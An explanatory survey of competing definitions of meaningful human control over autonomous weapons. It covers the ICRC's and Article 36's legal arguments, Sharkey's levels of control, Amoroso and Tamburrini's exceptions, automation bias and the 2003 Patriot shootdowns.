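# Rival definitions of "meaningful human control" over weapons

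## The stages at which people can control a weapon

Meaningful human control (MHC) is the phrase campaigners, lawyers and diplomats most often use for the control people must keep over weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves. Nearly all of them agree that some control must remain, but they disagree about how much is enough, who should exercise it and when. Some want a person to decide on each target, while others would accept careful design and testing followed by a commander's informed decision to launch.

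An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without a person intervening. Such weapons are not new or necessarily sophisticated. In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first issued in October 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) includes mines, certain loitering munitions and the close-in systems that shoot down incoming missiles. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or home in on a target that a person has already picked, as well as software that only advises human planners.

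### After activation

Once a person has activated the weapon, its sensors measure heat, light, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals around it. The weapon compares these readings with a target profile, the set of sensor readings that it treats as a target. A profile might combine the radar signature of a type of military vehicle with its speed and direction of travel. When the readings match, the weapon strikes. A simple landmine does this without artificial intelligence, using a profile that is little more than pressure on a plate.

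*Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer 2021) describes a loitering munition as a weapon that stays over an area for a prolonged period, waiting for targets to appear. Suppose a commander sends one to search a coastal district for enemy air-defence radars for two hours. She knows the target profile, the district and the time limit, but not which radar will trigger the munition, exactly when it will strike, or who will be standing next to the radar. With an ordinary guided missile, she would have chosen the object, the place and the moment herself.

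How much this ignorance matters depends on the target profile and the surroundings. The ICRC compares a weapon that responds to the signature of a type of enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger, with one that targets utility trucks converted for military use. Civilians fleeing the fighting may be driving trucks of the same shape.

The steps that a weapon performs alone (identifying, selecting and applying force to a target) are its critical functions. Lists of them vary a little. In 2014 the ICRC named acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets, according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Military planners often divide the process into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren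 and Wood (2026) use that sequence to argue that autonomy belongs to particular functions and not to a whole weapon. They worry much less about a machine that tracks a target a person has identified than about one that finds the target itself and then hands the tracking to a person.

One verb in the list can affect which weapons a rule covers. States discuss these weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under a treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group's chair restored "identify" alongside "select and engage" in its draft text, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a bulletin on the talks, records a concern that this would narrow the category. A weapon that relies on a person or another machine to identify targets might then fall outside the definition, even if it does everything else on its own.

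### The legal rules and the unit they apply to

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, restricts what a user may do with any weapon. Under the rule of distinction, a party may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A tank is a military objective by nature. A hotel becomes one when troops are using it and destroying it would therefore bring a military advantage, and it stops being one when they leave. Nobody may attack a soldier who is surrendering or defenceless because of wounds, and a soldier can gain or lose this protection within seconds. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to take all feasible steps to limit that harm.

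These rules apply mostly to an "attack", the unit of military action over which people must make legal judgements. Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". An attack may include several strikes, but when a weapon can strike repeatedly on its own, lawyers disagree about where one attack ends and the next starts. Each strike might count as a separate attack, or everything after activation might form a single attack. Lawyers also disagree about whether the attack begins when a person switches the weapon on or when an object sets it off.

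The ICRC argues that an attack occurs each time the weapon selects and engages a particular person or object, and that all of these attacks begin at activation. It reasons that only humans can make the legal assessments and that, by definition, no human intervenes after activation, so the assessments have to come before it. It also draws a comparison with mines, because an amended protocol to the CCW applies several of the usual rules on attacks at the moment when soldiers lay the mine.

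If the munition's two hours over the coast are one attack, a general judgement at launch may be enough for every strike. If each strike is a separate attack, either the commander must have judged all the possible strikes in advance or somebody must judge each one as it happens.

### Design, activation and engagement

People can shape what an autonomous weapon does at three stages: design, when they build and test it; activation, when they decide to launch it or switch it on; and engagement, when it selects and strikes a target.

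At the design stage, engineers choose the sensors and write the target profile. They can also build in a maximum running time, a self-destruct mechanism or a means of recall. Testers measure how reliably the weapon recognises what it should. Government lawyers review whether its use would breach international law, as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to do for new weapons. A commander may later be able to choose among settings, but she cannot correct a target profile that also matches school buses.

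UNIDIR reports that some participants in the debate think a reliable and predictable design can provide enough human control, even if nobody is involved in each targeting decision. The same paper gives reasons to doubt this. A system that is predictable to its programmer may surprise a commander, and a predictable action can have unexpected results in a particular place. Soldiers have also always used weapons in settings they weren't designed for. Testing gives even less assurance when machine learning allows a weapon's functioning to change after activation, a possibility that the ICRC singles out as a danger.

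Commanders and operators, who may be different people, control the activation stage. The commander plans or decides on the attack, and the operator launches or supervises the weapon. Together they can decide whether to use it, against which type of target, over what area and for how long, and they can find out whether civilians are likely to enter the area. UNIDIR cites an early time limit in the Hague Convention of 1907, which restricted how long unanchored sea mines could stay active, but asks what would stop a user from reactivating a weapon each time its period ran out.

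The ICRC reads the law as requiring the user, at activation, to judge every strike the weapon could make throughout its area and period of operation, allowing for foreseeable changes before each strike. Nobody can do that for a weapon with a broad target profile that roams a city for a week, so the ICRC wants tight limits on targets and surroundings. Once the weapon is under way, the commander cannot change the target profile, the area or the quality of her information unless she still has a link to the weapon.

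British policy was the subject of an early dispute over whether control at this stage is enough. In June 2013 a minister told the House of Commons that some defensive systems could operate automatically but that "there is always a person involved in setting the parameters of any such mode", according to the debate transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013). The campaign group Article 36 had already rejected that standard in April. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) observed that nobody envisaged an autonomous weapon for which a human would not set some parameters. The standard therefore cannot separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones.

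At the engagement stage, an operator may be able to approve a strike, cancel it or only watch, depending on the communications link and the time available. ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human supervisor who can intervene, although armed forces have used mines with far fewer restraints. UNIDIR raises two difficulties with relying on this last stage. An enemy may jam the link, or the weapon may operate where no link is feasible. Machines may also act faster than people can follow when opponents have similar technology.

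### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the debate describes control at the engagement stage by where people stand in relation to the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to strike it and striking. With a person in the loop, the weapon strikes only after a person approves. With a person on the loop, it strikes by itself while somebody monitors it and can stop it. With people out of the loop, it runs and nobody can intervene.

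Governments and scholars do not agree on which of these arrangements counts as autonomous. The United States definition, which Lundgren and Wood quote, includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, if the weapons can engage targets without further input. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, collected twelve official definitions. One of these, a French definition from 2016, required a total absence of human supervision and described such weapons as not yet existing. Under Taddeo and Blanchard's own proposal, an autonomous weapon can have people in, on or out of the loop. Under the definition of an autonomous weapon given above, a system that must wait for approval of every target is not autonomous, but a supervised one is.

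The labels also leave out what the person knows. UNIDIR based control on knowledge, holding that the operator and the commander should understand the weapon's functions and effects and be aware of the situation on the ground. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, lists ways this can fail. The controller may be poorly trained, misunderstand how the system reaches its results, trust it more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias), or know too little about the surroundings to see when to step in.

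A person can be in the loop and still lack the time or information to judge a target. An operator might approve a marked shape on a screen within seconds, without being able to check what it is. A commander who sends a munition over the coast might be unable to recall it but have studied the district for days and have good evidence that only military radars there emit the signal in its target profile. If being in the loop were the only test, the operator would have more control, though the commander has much better grounds for her decision. Article 36 (2015) similarly told British members of parliament that control has to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

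### Where the phrase came from

The term "human control" was in use before "meaningful" was added to it. Experts convened by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control warned of the loss of human control in 2010, and a 2012 United States directive used the term in its definition of semi-autonomous weapons. UNIDIR credits the full phrase to Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that shares its name with the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons.

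Article 36's 2013 paper was a reply to the British government. Ministers had promised that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence note had said it was "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors. The note added that this would be legal if the system could be shown to assess the legal principles properly. The promise therefore meant little until somebody explained what "control" required. Article 36 asked for meaningful human control "over individual attacks", so that control would apply to the attack, the unit used in law.

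The organisation sent briefing papers to delegates at CCW meetings in November 2013 and May 2014. At the May meeting, many states welcomed the concept as a basis for discussion, and others wanted more study. According to Taddeo and Blanchard's summary of that meeting, participants also discussed human involvement in design, testing, review, training and use, so the idea of spreading control over several stages is about as old as the phrase's use in diplomacy.

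UNIDIR noticed in the same year that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks". The shortened phrase could mean control over the weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack, so people could endorse it while wanting different things. In April 2016 Article 36 published a paper on the "key elements" of the concept, which is listed on its page *Human control and autonomous weapons* (2016). That month *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic (IHRC), defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without such control. Under that definition, banning the weapons and requiring control amount to much the same thing, because any weapon under meaningful control falls outside the ban.

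Governments meanwhile preferred other terms. The United States directive uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a British minister promised "effective control" in 2013. Article 36 itself used the word "sufficient" when it explained what kind of control fell short. These adjectives are hard to tell apart unless someone explains what they require. Replacing "control" with "judgement" changes the meaning more clearly, since a commander can exercise judgement before launch and have no control afterwards. UNIDIR called judgement the more passive of the two. The GGE's December text, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), combines them as "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

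UNIDIR doubted that "meaningful human control" needed a precise definition, since IHL already works with undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". But a commander or weapons reviewer has to know what to do differently because of the phrase. Any definition must therefore say whether people exercise control in design, at activation or at engagement, and what the operator must know and do for that control to count as meaningful.

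## Article 36's demand for human judgement over each attack

Article 36 built its case on two claims that it expected few governments to dispute. The first is that a machine should not apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses "fire" when a computer prompts them, without understanding why, is not exercising control. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), Article 36's memorandum for CCW delegates, illustrates the first with a weapon that roams at will and kills people without reporting back, and the second with a person who presses a button every time a light comes on and has no other information.

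Both claims leave much unresolved. For example, a commander who chooses a munition's target profile and search area does more than press a button when prompted, but she does not know which object it will strike. Article 36 turned to the law of armed conflict to work out whether this is enough control.

### The legal argument

Article 36 gave the argument in full in an April 2016 paper on the key elements of control, which its managing partner, Richard Moyes, prepared for a CCW meeting. He began by arguing that IHL places its duties on human beings, individually or collectively. A machine that fires at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle is running a process, not applying the rule of distinction. A commander has to anticipate the results of that process when she decides whether the attack is lawful.

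Three articles of Additional Protocol I then attach human judgements to attacks. Under Article 51, an attack is indiscriminate unless the attacker directs it at a specific military objective. Under Article 52, whether an object is a military objective depends on the circumstances at the time, as with the hotel that troops occupy and then leave. Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. They must verify the objective and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

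Article 36 concludes that people must judge each attack against its own objective, in the circumstances at the time, and must have some way to act on that judgement. A machine therefore may not set its own military objective, or move from one attack to another without a new legal judgement by a person. Engineers cannot meet this duty in advance by programming the judgement into the weapon, because the law requires a decision in each case.

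Article 36's case for human judgement does not depend on how well the machine performs. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence described distinction and proportionality as problems that would be difficult for a machine "to solve", and thought that good enough artificial intelligence might arrive in less than 15 years. Article 36 answered in 2013 that proportionality has no solution of that kind. Nobody can state the point at which expected civilian harm becomes excessive, so commanders have to make a moral judgement, and the law develops as people argue over those judgements. People also give the rules their force by choosing to obey them when they could do otherwise. Hardly anyone would want to deploy a machine that could choose to break the law, so a machine's obedience cannot give the rules force in the same way.

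Article 36's argument is stronger on who must judge an attack than on when they must judge it. A commander who sends a munition to search the coast for radars could reply that she did judge the attack, at launch, in the circumstances she expected. The ICRC accepts judgement at activation, so long as it covers every strike the weapon could make. Article 36 grants that existing law does not straightforwardly put a very narrow limit on autonomous weapons. It also accepts that one attack may include several strikes on several objects so, unlike some scholars, it does not ask a person to approve every target. How strict its demand is therefore depends heavily on how much a single attack may include.

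### How an attack could grow

The law does not specify how wide an area an attack may cover or how long it may last. If the commander's superiors sent a hundred munitions to destroy every air-defence radar in the country over a month, and called the whole operation one attack, a single legal judgement at the start would cover all of it.

Article 36 fears that autonomy will push the law in this direction. Armed forces usually plan at a tactical level (particular engagements), an operational level (a campaign) and a strategic level (the war as a whole). Today people make legal judgements about attacks at the tactical level. If they made them only at the strategic level, they could find a large operation lawful on its expected overall results even though some of its strikes would be unlawful. Someone who assesses a small area over a short time can take account of the clinic beside one radar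 or the market near another, but civilians would lose that protection if a single assessment covered a month of strikes across a country.

Heather Roff and Moyes conclude from this, in their briefing paper *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), that an order from the people who planned the campaign does not count as control over the attacks within it. They hold that somebody has to order each attack at the tactical level and judge its legality there.

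Governments might answer that they already review new weapons for compliance with the law. Article 36 replies that autonomous weapons would change the standard reviewers apply to them if armed forces came to call a month of strikes one attack because the weapons made such long operations possible.

The Dutch government raised a harder objection in a 2017 working paper. It regarded meaningful human control as a standard that follows from existing law and practice, and argued partly on that basis that states need no specific new rule. If Article 36 is right that IHL already requires judgement over each attack, its call for a new treaty obligation looks redundant. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) argues that states should write the principle down even if current law implies it, because autonomy threatens to erode established legal terms. That is persuasive only if the terms are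 at risk. Article 36 predicted that the meaning of "attack" would be stretched, but named no state that had claimed so broad a reading. Lawyers already disagree about where an attack ends, however, and a state that wanted a broad reading could exploit that disagreement.

### What people must know and do

In April 2013 Article 36 listed three requirements: adequate information, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. By 2016 the list had become four "key elements", which added requirements for the technology and for the ability to intervene.

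The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. A predictable weapon responds in expected ways. A reliable one seldom fails, and when it does, it doesn't cause outcomes its makers should have prevented. A transparent one works in a way its users can understand. Designers and testers are mainly responsible for meeting these demands, but operators need training to make use of these qualities. Roff and Moyes also want designers to build for the people who will use the weapon, rather than for an ideal user in a laboratory.

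Those who plan or decide on the attack also need accurate information about their aim, including the results they want to avoid, and about the weapon and the surroundings. They need to know which objects will set the weapon off, including unintended ones, and what its warhead does, since a large blast endangers far more bystanders than a narrow projectile. They also need to know the surroundings, above all where civilians are.

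This demand can be hard to meet with existing weapons. A sensor-fused weapon, once fired over an area, searches for objects that match set parameters, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and strikes the first match. Article 36 (2014) pointed out that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also match. Neither manufacturers nor governments had published which civilian objects would match, or what tests they had run to find out. Without that knowledge, a commander might study the area carefully and still misjudge the risk.

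Article 36 also asks for timely judgement and action. A person must activate the weapon while the information behind the decision is still fresh, and if the weapon will run for a long time, someone may need to be able to stop it. Article 36's 2017 paper turned this into questions for weapons reviewers about what the system reports back, whether that is enough for a commander to decide if it should continue, and whether she can switch it off or change its settings. Roff and Moyes are less strict. They allow another system to intervene instead of a person, and say that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. An automatic cut-out may well make a weapon safer, but it doesn't give anyone a chance to judge the attack, which was the reason for demanding control.

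The last element is accountability. The commander must answer for the attack, and the people who make and maintain the weapon or supply information about its targets must answer for their part.

The four elements can require different amounts of control over the same weapon. Article 36 gives the example of Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile whose radar compares what it detects with a target signature in its memory. Users can stop the missile from searching until it reaches a chosen point, or have it accept targets only inside a designated box. Yet the Peace Research Institute Oslo reported that the missile's ability to select targets by itself did not suit the war in Afghanistan, where the rules of engagement required a person to monitor it until impact. Additional mechanisms for human oversight of the final target followed.

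### Why area and duration matter

A commander can understand her weapon perfectly and still fail to predict what it will do, because that also depends on what it encounters. Suppose a civilian vehicle matching the target profile passes through each square kilometre of a district once every ten hours on average. A weapon that searches one square kilometre for six minutes would encounter one in about one launch in a hundred. A weapon that searches 20 square kilometres for two hours would encounter about four per launch.

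Article 36 concludes that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer running time necessarily mean less control. Vehicles and people come and go in ways that nobody could foresee at launch, and the commander's purpose may change while the weapon is still searching. The condition about surroundings matters because a commander may understand a wide stretch of open sea better than a few streets. In 2017, Article 36 also suggested that a weapon with a broad target profile might need to be limited to a smaller area and a shorter time than one with a narrow profile.

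The claim holds only if the commander's information stays the same. A commander with a drone watching all 20 square kilometres and a reliable link to the munition may be able to prevent a mistaken strike that another commander, with a smaller area and no link, could not. Area and duration determine how much a commander has to know, but judging whether she is in control also requires comparing that with what she does know and what she can do about it. Without such surveillance or a link, limits on area and time may be the only protection left after launch.

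### Control before, during and after fighting

Roff and Moyes place these requirements in three layers. Before a war, control covers design, development, purchase and training. During the fighting, commanders consider the weapon, the guidance that comes with it and their knowledge of the situation when judging a particular attack. Afterwards, investigators and courts establish who was responsible.

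The middle layer matters most because it covers the period when a weapon identifies, selects and strikes targets. The other layers support it, since testing a weapon in realistic conditions helps the commander predict what it will do, and the prospect of facing consequences gives people a reason to take care. But Roff and Moyes do not let good design replace the commander's judgement. A weapon's makers can tell her where it works predictably, but she has to find out whether she is in such a place.

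They acknowledged a weakness in the first layer. They wanted engineers to take responsibility for how others might use their work, and cited the moratorium that biologists placed on recombinant DNA research in the 1970s. But they said that there was no agreement on the kind of control weapons designers should build in, and that military and commercial secrecy hampered public discussion of it.

Roff and Moyes rely on existing law for accountability. A commander answers for crimes that she failed to prevent or punish if she had "effective control" over the subordinates who committed them. Roff and Moyes argue that lawyers can use this framework to hold people responsible for the autonomous weapons they control, if lawyers treat those weapons as tools rather than agents. The analogy is imperfect because tools, unlike subordinates, cannot commit crimes. Roff and Moyes accept that states may have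 to refine the rules on recklessness or dereliction of duty.

### No threshold

A commander cannot tell from the four elements how much control is enough, and Article 36 has never claimed otherwise. In 2016 it called meaningful human control "a space for discussion and negotiation", and in 2017 it described the term as a placeholder. It was willing to accept "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" instead, but preferred "meaningful" because "appropriate" ties the standard to the context and "effective" ties it to results.

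In its own example, a weapon that strikes each vehicle in a group of fighting vehicles might be acceptable if the group is in a bounded area that the commander knows. As the vehicles spread over a larger area that she knows less well, her legal assessment eventually becomes unreasonable, but neither the law nor the key elements specify at what point.

Several governments complained that the concept was vague. Article 36 replied in its *Remarks prepared for the CCW debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2015) that some of them were also promising to keep weapons under human control at all times, and should be able to explain how. That is a fair reply to a government that makes the promise and refuses to explain it, but two governments could still endorse the phrase and disagree about what control it requires. Roff and Moyes regard that decision as political, with states favouring different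 answers according to their interests.

The framework still rules out weapons that their users cannot understand, that choose their own military objectives or that start new attacks without being told to. But two people who honestly applied all four elements could disagree about the munition over the coast.

### From a placeholder to treaty rules

Campaigners have since tried to turn the elements into duties, though at first they did not all want the same thing. In 2016, Human Rights Watch and IHRC wrote that empathy can restrain killing only if humans control "whom to target and when to fire", which came closer to asking for approval of individual targets than Article 36 did.

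In *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and Harvard and her law students combined many of these demands for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Article 36 had helped to found. *Key Elements* recommends that the operator understand the weapon and its surroundings and have time to deliberate. The weapon should be predictable and reliable, send back relevant information and allow a person to intervene after activation. States could limit the area, the duration, the types of target and the delay between a person's legal assessment and the strike. Docherty considered none of these components sufficient alone and left open which ones a treaty should make compulsory.

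She proposed a general obligation to keep meaningful human control over "the use of force", backed by prohibitions on some weapons and duties for the use of the rest. Unlike Article 36's "individual attacks", this wording would cover policing as well as war, which is an advantage if police forces acquire such weapons. But the argument from Articles 51, 52 and 57 does not extend to policing, where different rules govern the use of force.

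The prohibitions became more definite over time. Docherty's examples included weapons too complex for their users to understand. Stop Killer Robots' *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021) adds weapons whose location and duration of operation nobody can limit, and the campaign's *Our policies* covers those whose area, running time or type of target could change during an operation without human approval. In the campaign's view, no user, however careful, could have meaningful control over any of these weapons.

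Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) contains its most compact version of the rules. Users must sufficiently understand the weapon, including what will trigger it, sufficiently evaluate the place where they intend to use it, and limit the weapon's area of operation and running time enough to apply existing law meaningfully. States would ban any system that cannot be used this way. The list is not exhaustive, but it omits intervention after launch, which was one of the four key elements in 2016. In this version, users exercise most of their control at activation.

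The group's position on air defence confirms this reading. Article 36 counts anti-missile systems such as Iron Dome and Aegis as autonomous weapons, but says people can use them with meaningful control because users can understand what triggers them and decide where and for how long they operate. Its treaty would therefore leave them legal, subject to the duties on users.

Article 36 would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. This ban has little to do with control, since the campaign wants it to apply even when people keep such a weapon under control. The campaign regards killing a person on the basis of sensor data as dehumanising. Article 36 adds that these weapons might fail to spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Someone could accept its whole account of control and still reject this ban, or support the ban and want much stricter control over weapons aimed at tanks.

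More recent statements have put increasing weight on what the user can explain. In its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary General* (2024), Stop Killer Robots (the campaign's later name) asks that users anticipate the effects of an attack and be able to explain them afterwards. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objects that the GGE deleted a requirement for effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible, and calls those qualities essential to meaningful control. By August, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) was urging states to negotiate a treaty from the group's text, even though the text did not ban weapons that target people.

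The two original claims have since been applied outside autonomous weapons. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) called on states to stop relying on AI systems that recommend targets until there are international rules for them. A person still decides to attack, but they say, without giving figures, that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation. If they are right, some of the people approving those targets are in much the same position as the person who presses a button when a light comes on.

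## A person choosing or approving each target

Article 36 lets one human judgement cover several strikes. Some scholars take a stricter view and want a person to decide on each target, which places control at the engagement stage. Much of their work builds on that of Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009.

Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), a paper for CCW delegates, discusses psychology before law. People reason quickly and automatically when they ride a bicycle, and slowly and deliberately when they make a diplomatic decision. Automatic reasoning starts first. People can override it, but that takes attention, which they can easily lose under stress or in a hurry.

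Automatic reasoning works badly for judging targets because it settles on an answer without looking for reasons to doubt it. Someone who sees men loading muckrakes onto a truck may conclude that they are loading rifles. An observer may mistake a man firing a gun for a fighter if they haven't noticed the wolf hunting his goats. People reasoning this way also tend to accept the suggestions they receive, including targets proposed by a computer. Sharkey therefore asks whether a way of controlling a weapon leaves the person able to deliberate.

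### Sharkey's five levels

Engineers had long studied how people supervise machines, and Sharkey adapted their scales of control to weapons. He sets out five levels, from the most human control to the least:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program offers a list of targets, from which a person chooses.
3. A program picks a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
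4. A program picks a target and attacks it unless a person vetoes the attack within a limited time.
5. A program picks a target and attacks it with no human involvement.

Sharkey calls Level 1 the ideal. He would accept Level 2 if the person actually deliberates about the targets on the list, which takes time and freedom from distraction. He worries that a hurried operator given a ranked list will tend to take whatever is at the top.

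Sharkey rejects Levels 3, 4 and 5. At Level 3 the operator only has to agree, and he thinks people agree too easily. Level 4 has the same problem and gives the operator less time, and the attack goes ahead if nobody does anything. He argues that this undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians, such as the rule that an attacker must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. At Level 5 the weapon performs its critical functions alone.

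Sharkey's standard therefore excludes every autonomous weapon (Levels 4 and 5), and it also excludes weapons that cannot fire until somebody says yes.

The paper ends with five conditions for the commander or operator. She must have full awareness of the target area and its context when she starts a specific attack. She must be able to notice and react to anything that has changed since the attack was planned, such as a target that has lost its military use. She must take an active mental part in the attack. She must have enough time to deliberate about the target, the need to attack it and the harm that might result. She must also have a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

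Article 36 also asks for information and timely intervention, but for an attack as a whole, which may include several strikes. The commander who sends a munition over the coast for two hours might meet these requirements if she knows the district well, but she cannot meet Sharkey's, because she doesn't know which radar the munition will strike or what will be next to it at that moment. To meet his, the munition would have to report the radars it found and wait while she studied them and chose.

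The conditions seem to matter more than the levels. An officer with an hour, a live video feed and one proposed target can deliberate better than an officer who must pick from 30 targets in a minute, although the first is at Level 3 and the second at Level 2. The conditions are also very demanding if "full" awareness is taken literally. Artillery crews routinely fire at places they cannot see, and they cannot stop a shell once they have fired it.

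*Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article critical of the phrase "meaningful human control", objects that a person who releases a weapon from 4,000 miles away hardly seems to exercise such control. Under Sharkey's conditions, distance matters only if it reduces what the person knows or can do. A remote operator who watches a street for hours may know more about it than a pilot flying over it.

### Three jobs for the person

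Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini use Sharkey's levels with small changes. Their Level 4 covers any weapon that a person supervises and can override, whether or not the time to do so is short. Their Level 5 includes weapons whose mission a person defined at activation, so the coastal munition is at Level 5. More importantly, they explain why the person is there. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (2020), they give the person three jobs and count control as meaningful only if it allows the person to do all of them.

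One purpose of having a person choose or approve each target is to catch the weapon's failures, as a "fail-safe actor". Amoroso and Tamburrini point out in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019) that researchers who deliberately try to fool machine-learning systems have provoked errors that a human operator would easily notice. A person who looks at each target might stop a strike on civilians whom the weapon had mistaken for a legitimate target.

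The person must also be accountable. A criminal court must establish a state of mind, such as intent or knowledge, to convict someone of a war crime. If an autonomous weapon strikes a clinic, the commander can say she couldn't have predicted it, and the engineers can say they played only a limited part. Those excuses are harder to make for a person who decided on that target.

Finally, the person makes the moral choice. Amoroso and Tamburrini hold that a moral agent should make decisions to kill or injure people or destroy their property. Otherwise the people under attack, including soldiers, face nobody who could recognise their humanity. This reason would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

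### A strict default with exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that one level of control can suit every weapon. If people only set limits when activating a weapon, civilians may enter the area afterwards. If people only supervise the weapon, it may act too fast for them to follow. Requiring a person to select every target would avoid both problems, but it would prohibit the systems that shoot down incoming rockets, which armed forces have long used with little objection.

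Their solution is a default with exceptions. For every weapon and every use, a person must choose the target (Levels 1 and 2) unless states have agreed internationally on something less. Each exception takes the form of an if-then rule. The "if" part describes three things:

- what the mission is: whether it is offensive or defensive, whether planners know the targets in advance, and whether the targets are people or unoccupied objects;
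- where it takes place: above all, whether civilians or friendly forces are present;
- how the weapon works: whether it loiters, learns or operates in a swarm, since each of these makes it harder to predict.

In Amoroso and Tamburrini's if-then rules, the "then" part gives the level of control required. Approval is enough when planners have already picked the target, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. It is also enough for targets that appear during the mission in a simple environment such as the high seas. A veto is enough for defensive systems that fire only at objects, such as Iron Dome. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject control that ends at activation, except where the area and time are so narrow that people can reliably trace each strike to a human decision.

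One of Amoroso and Tamburrini's examples is a South Korean sentry robot in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. Its mission is defensive, but its targets are people, so the exception for systems like Iron Dome does not apply. The robot stays in one place, and they treat the zone as a simple environment without civilians, although a South Korean village lies inside it. On that assumption, the rules allow the robot to pick out an intruder by itself but not to fire until an operator approves. The operator checks whether the intruder is wounded or surrendering.

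If the army moved the same robot to a checkpoint in a city, the condition about civilians would no longer hold and a person would have to choose each target. Letting the robot learn new target profiles while in use would also be a strong reason to require this.

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject approval as a general policy because it is a poor safeguard against operators who trust the machine too much. But the sentry rule has the same weakness, since it relies on an approving operator to notice raised hands on a screen. They would reduce this risk through training and through weapons that present their data in a form people can understand and show the reasons for their suggestions. They concede that engineers do not yet know how to do this well enough for the more advanced learning systems.

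Under their rule, the default applies when states fail to agree on an exception, but it would bind only states that had accepted the treaty. Governments with missile defences are unlikely to accept the treaty before they have secured the exceptions they need. In 2020 Amoroso and Tamburrini already described the Geneva talks as deadlocked, mainly because the United States, Russia and other major military powers opposed regulation.

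### Automation bias

All of these rules make assumptions about how operators behave. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's proposals as correct and to ignore, or not look for, information that contradicts them. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite research showing that this bias gets worse when a person can only override decisions the machine has already made.

Sharkey's evidence against approval comes from an experiment that M. L. Cummings described in 2006. She tested an interface that operators used to supervise Tomahawk missiles in flight and to allocate them. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them became significantly less accurate. Sharkey does not give the number of operators or the size of the drop, so his account supports the claim that approval can fail, but not any estimate of how often it does.

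The share of errors an operator catches matters a great deal. If a program proposes 100 targets and 10 of them are civilian, an operator who catches half of the errors approves five strikes on civilians, while one who catches a tenth approves nine. Time probably accounts for much of the difference. At 15 minutes per target, the 100 decisions take 25 hours. An operator who has to finish them in an eight-hour shift has less than five minutes for each. A rule that requires approval but does not limit the workload could leave civilians with very little protection.

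### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot, an American air defence system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, which corresponds to Sharkey's Level 3. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, as at Level 4. In two of their 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three people.

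An RAF Tornado was lost over Kuwait on 22 March 2003, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that the battery had mistaken the aircraft for a hostile anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Caplin (2004) added that there was no single cause, and that the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had also failed.

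The same inquiry criticised how the Army had prepared the crew. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) quotes the inquiry's finding that crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that this crew had about a minute to decide. The criteria for recognising a missile were based on types from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. A 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training made the decision.

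Sharkey cites the Patriot losses as an example of how having only a short time to veto an attack impairs judgement. But according to the inquiry, the crew launched the missile, and Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes soldiers acting on the computer's recommendation. If that is right, people approved this target, and the case is evidence against hurried approval as much as against a veto.

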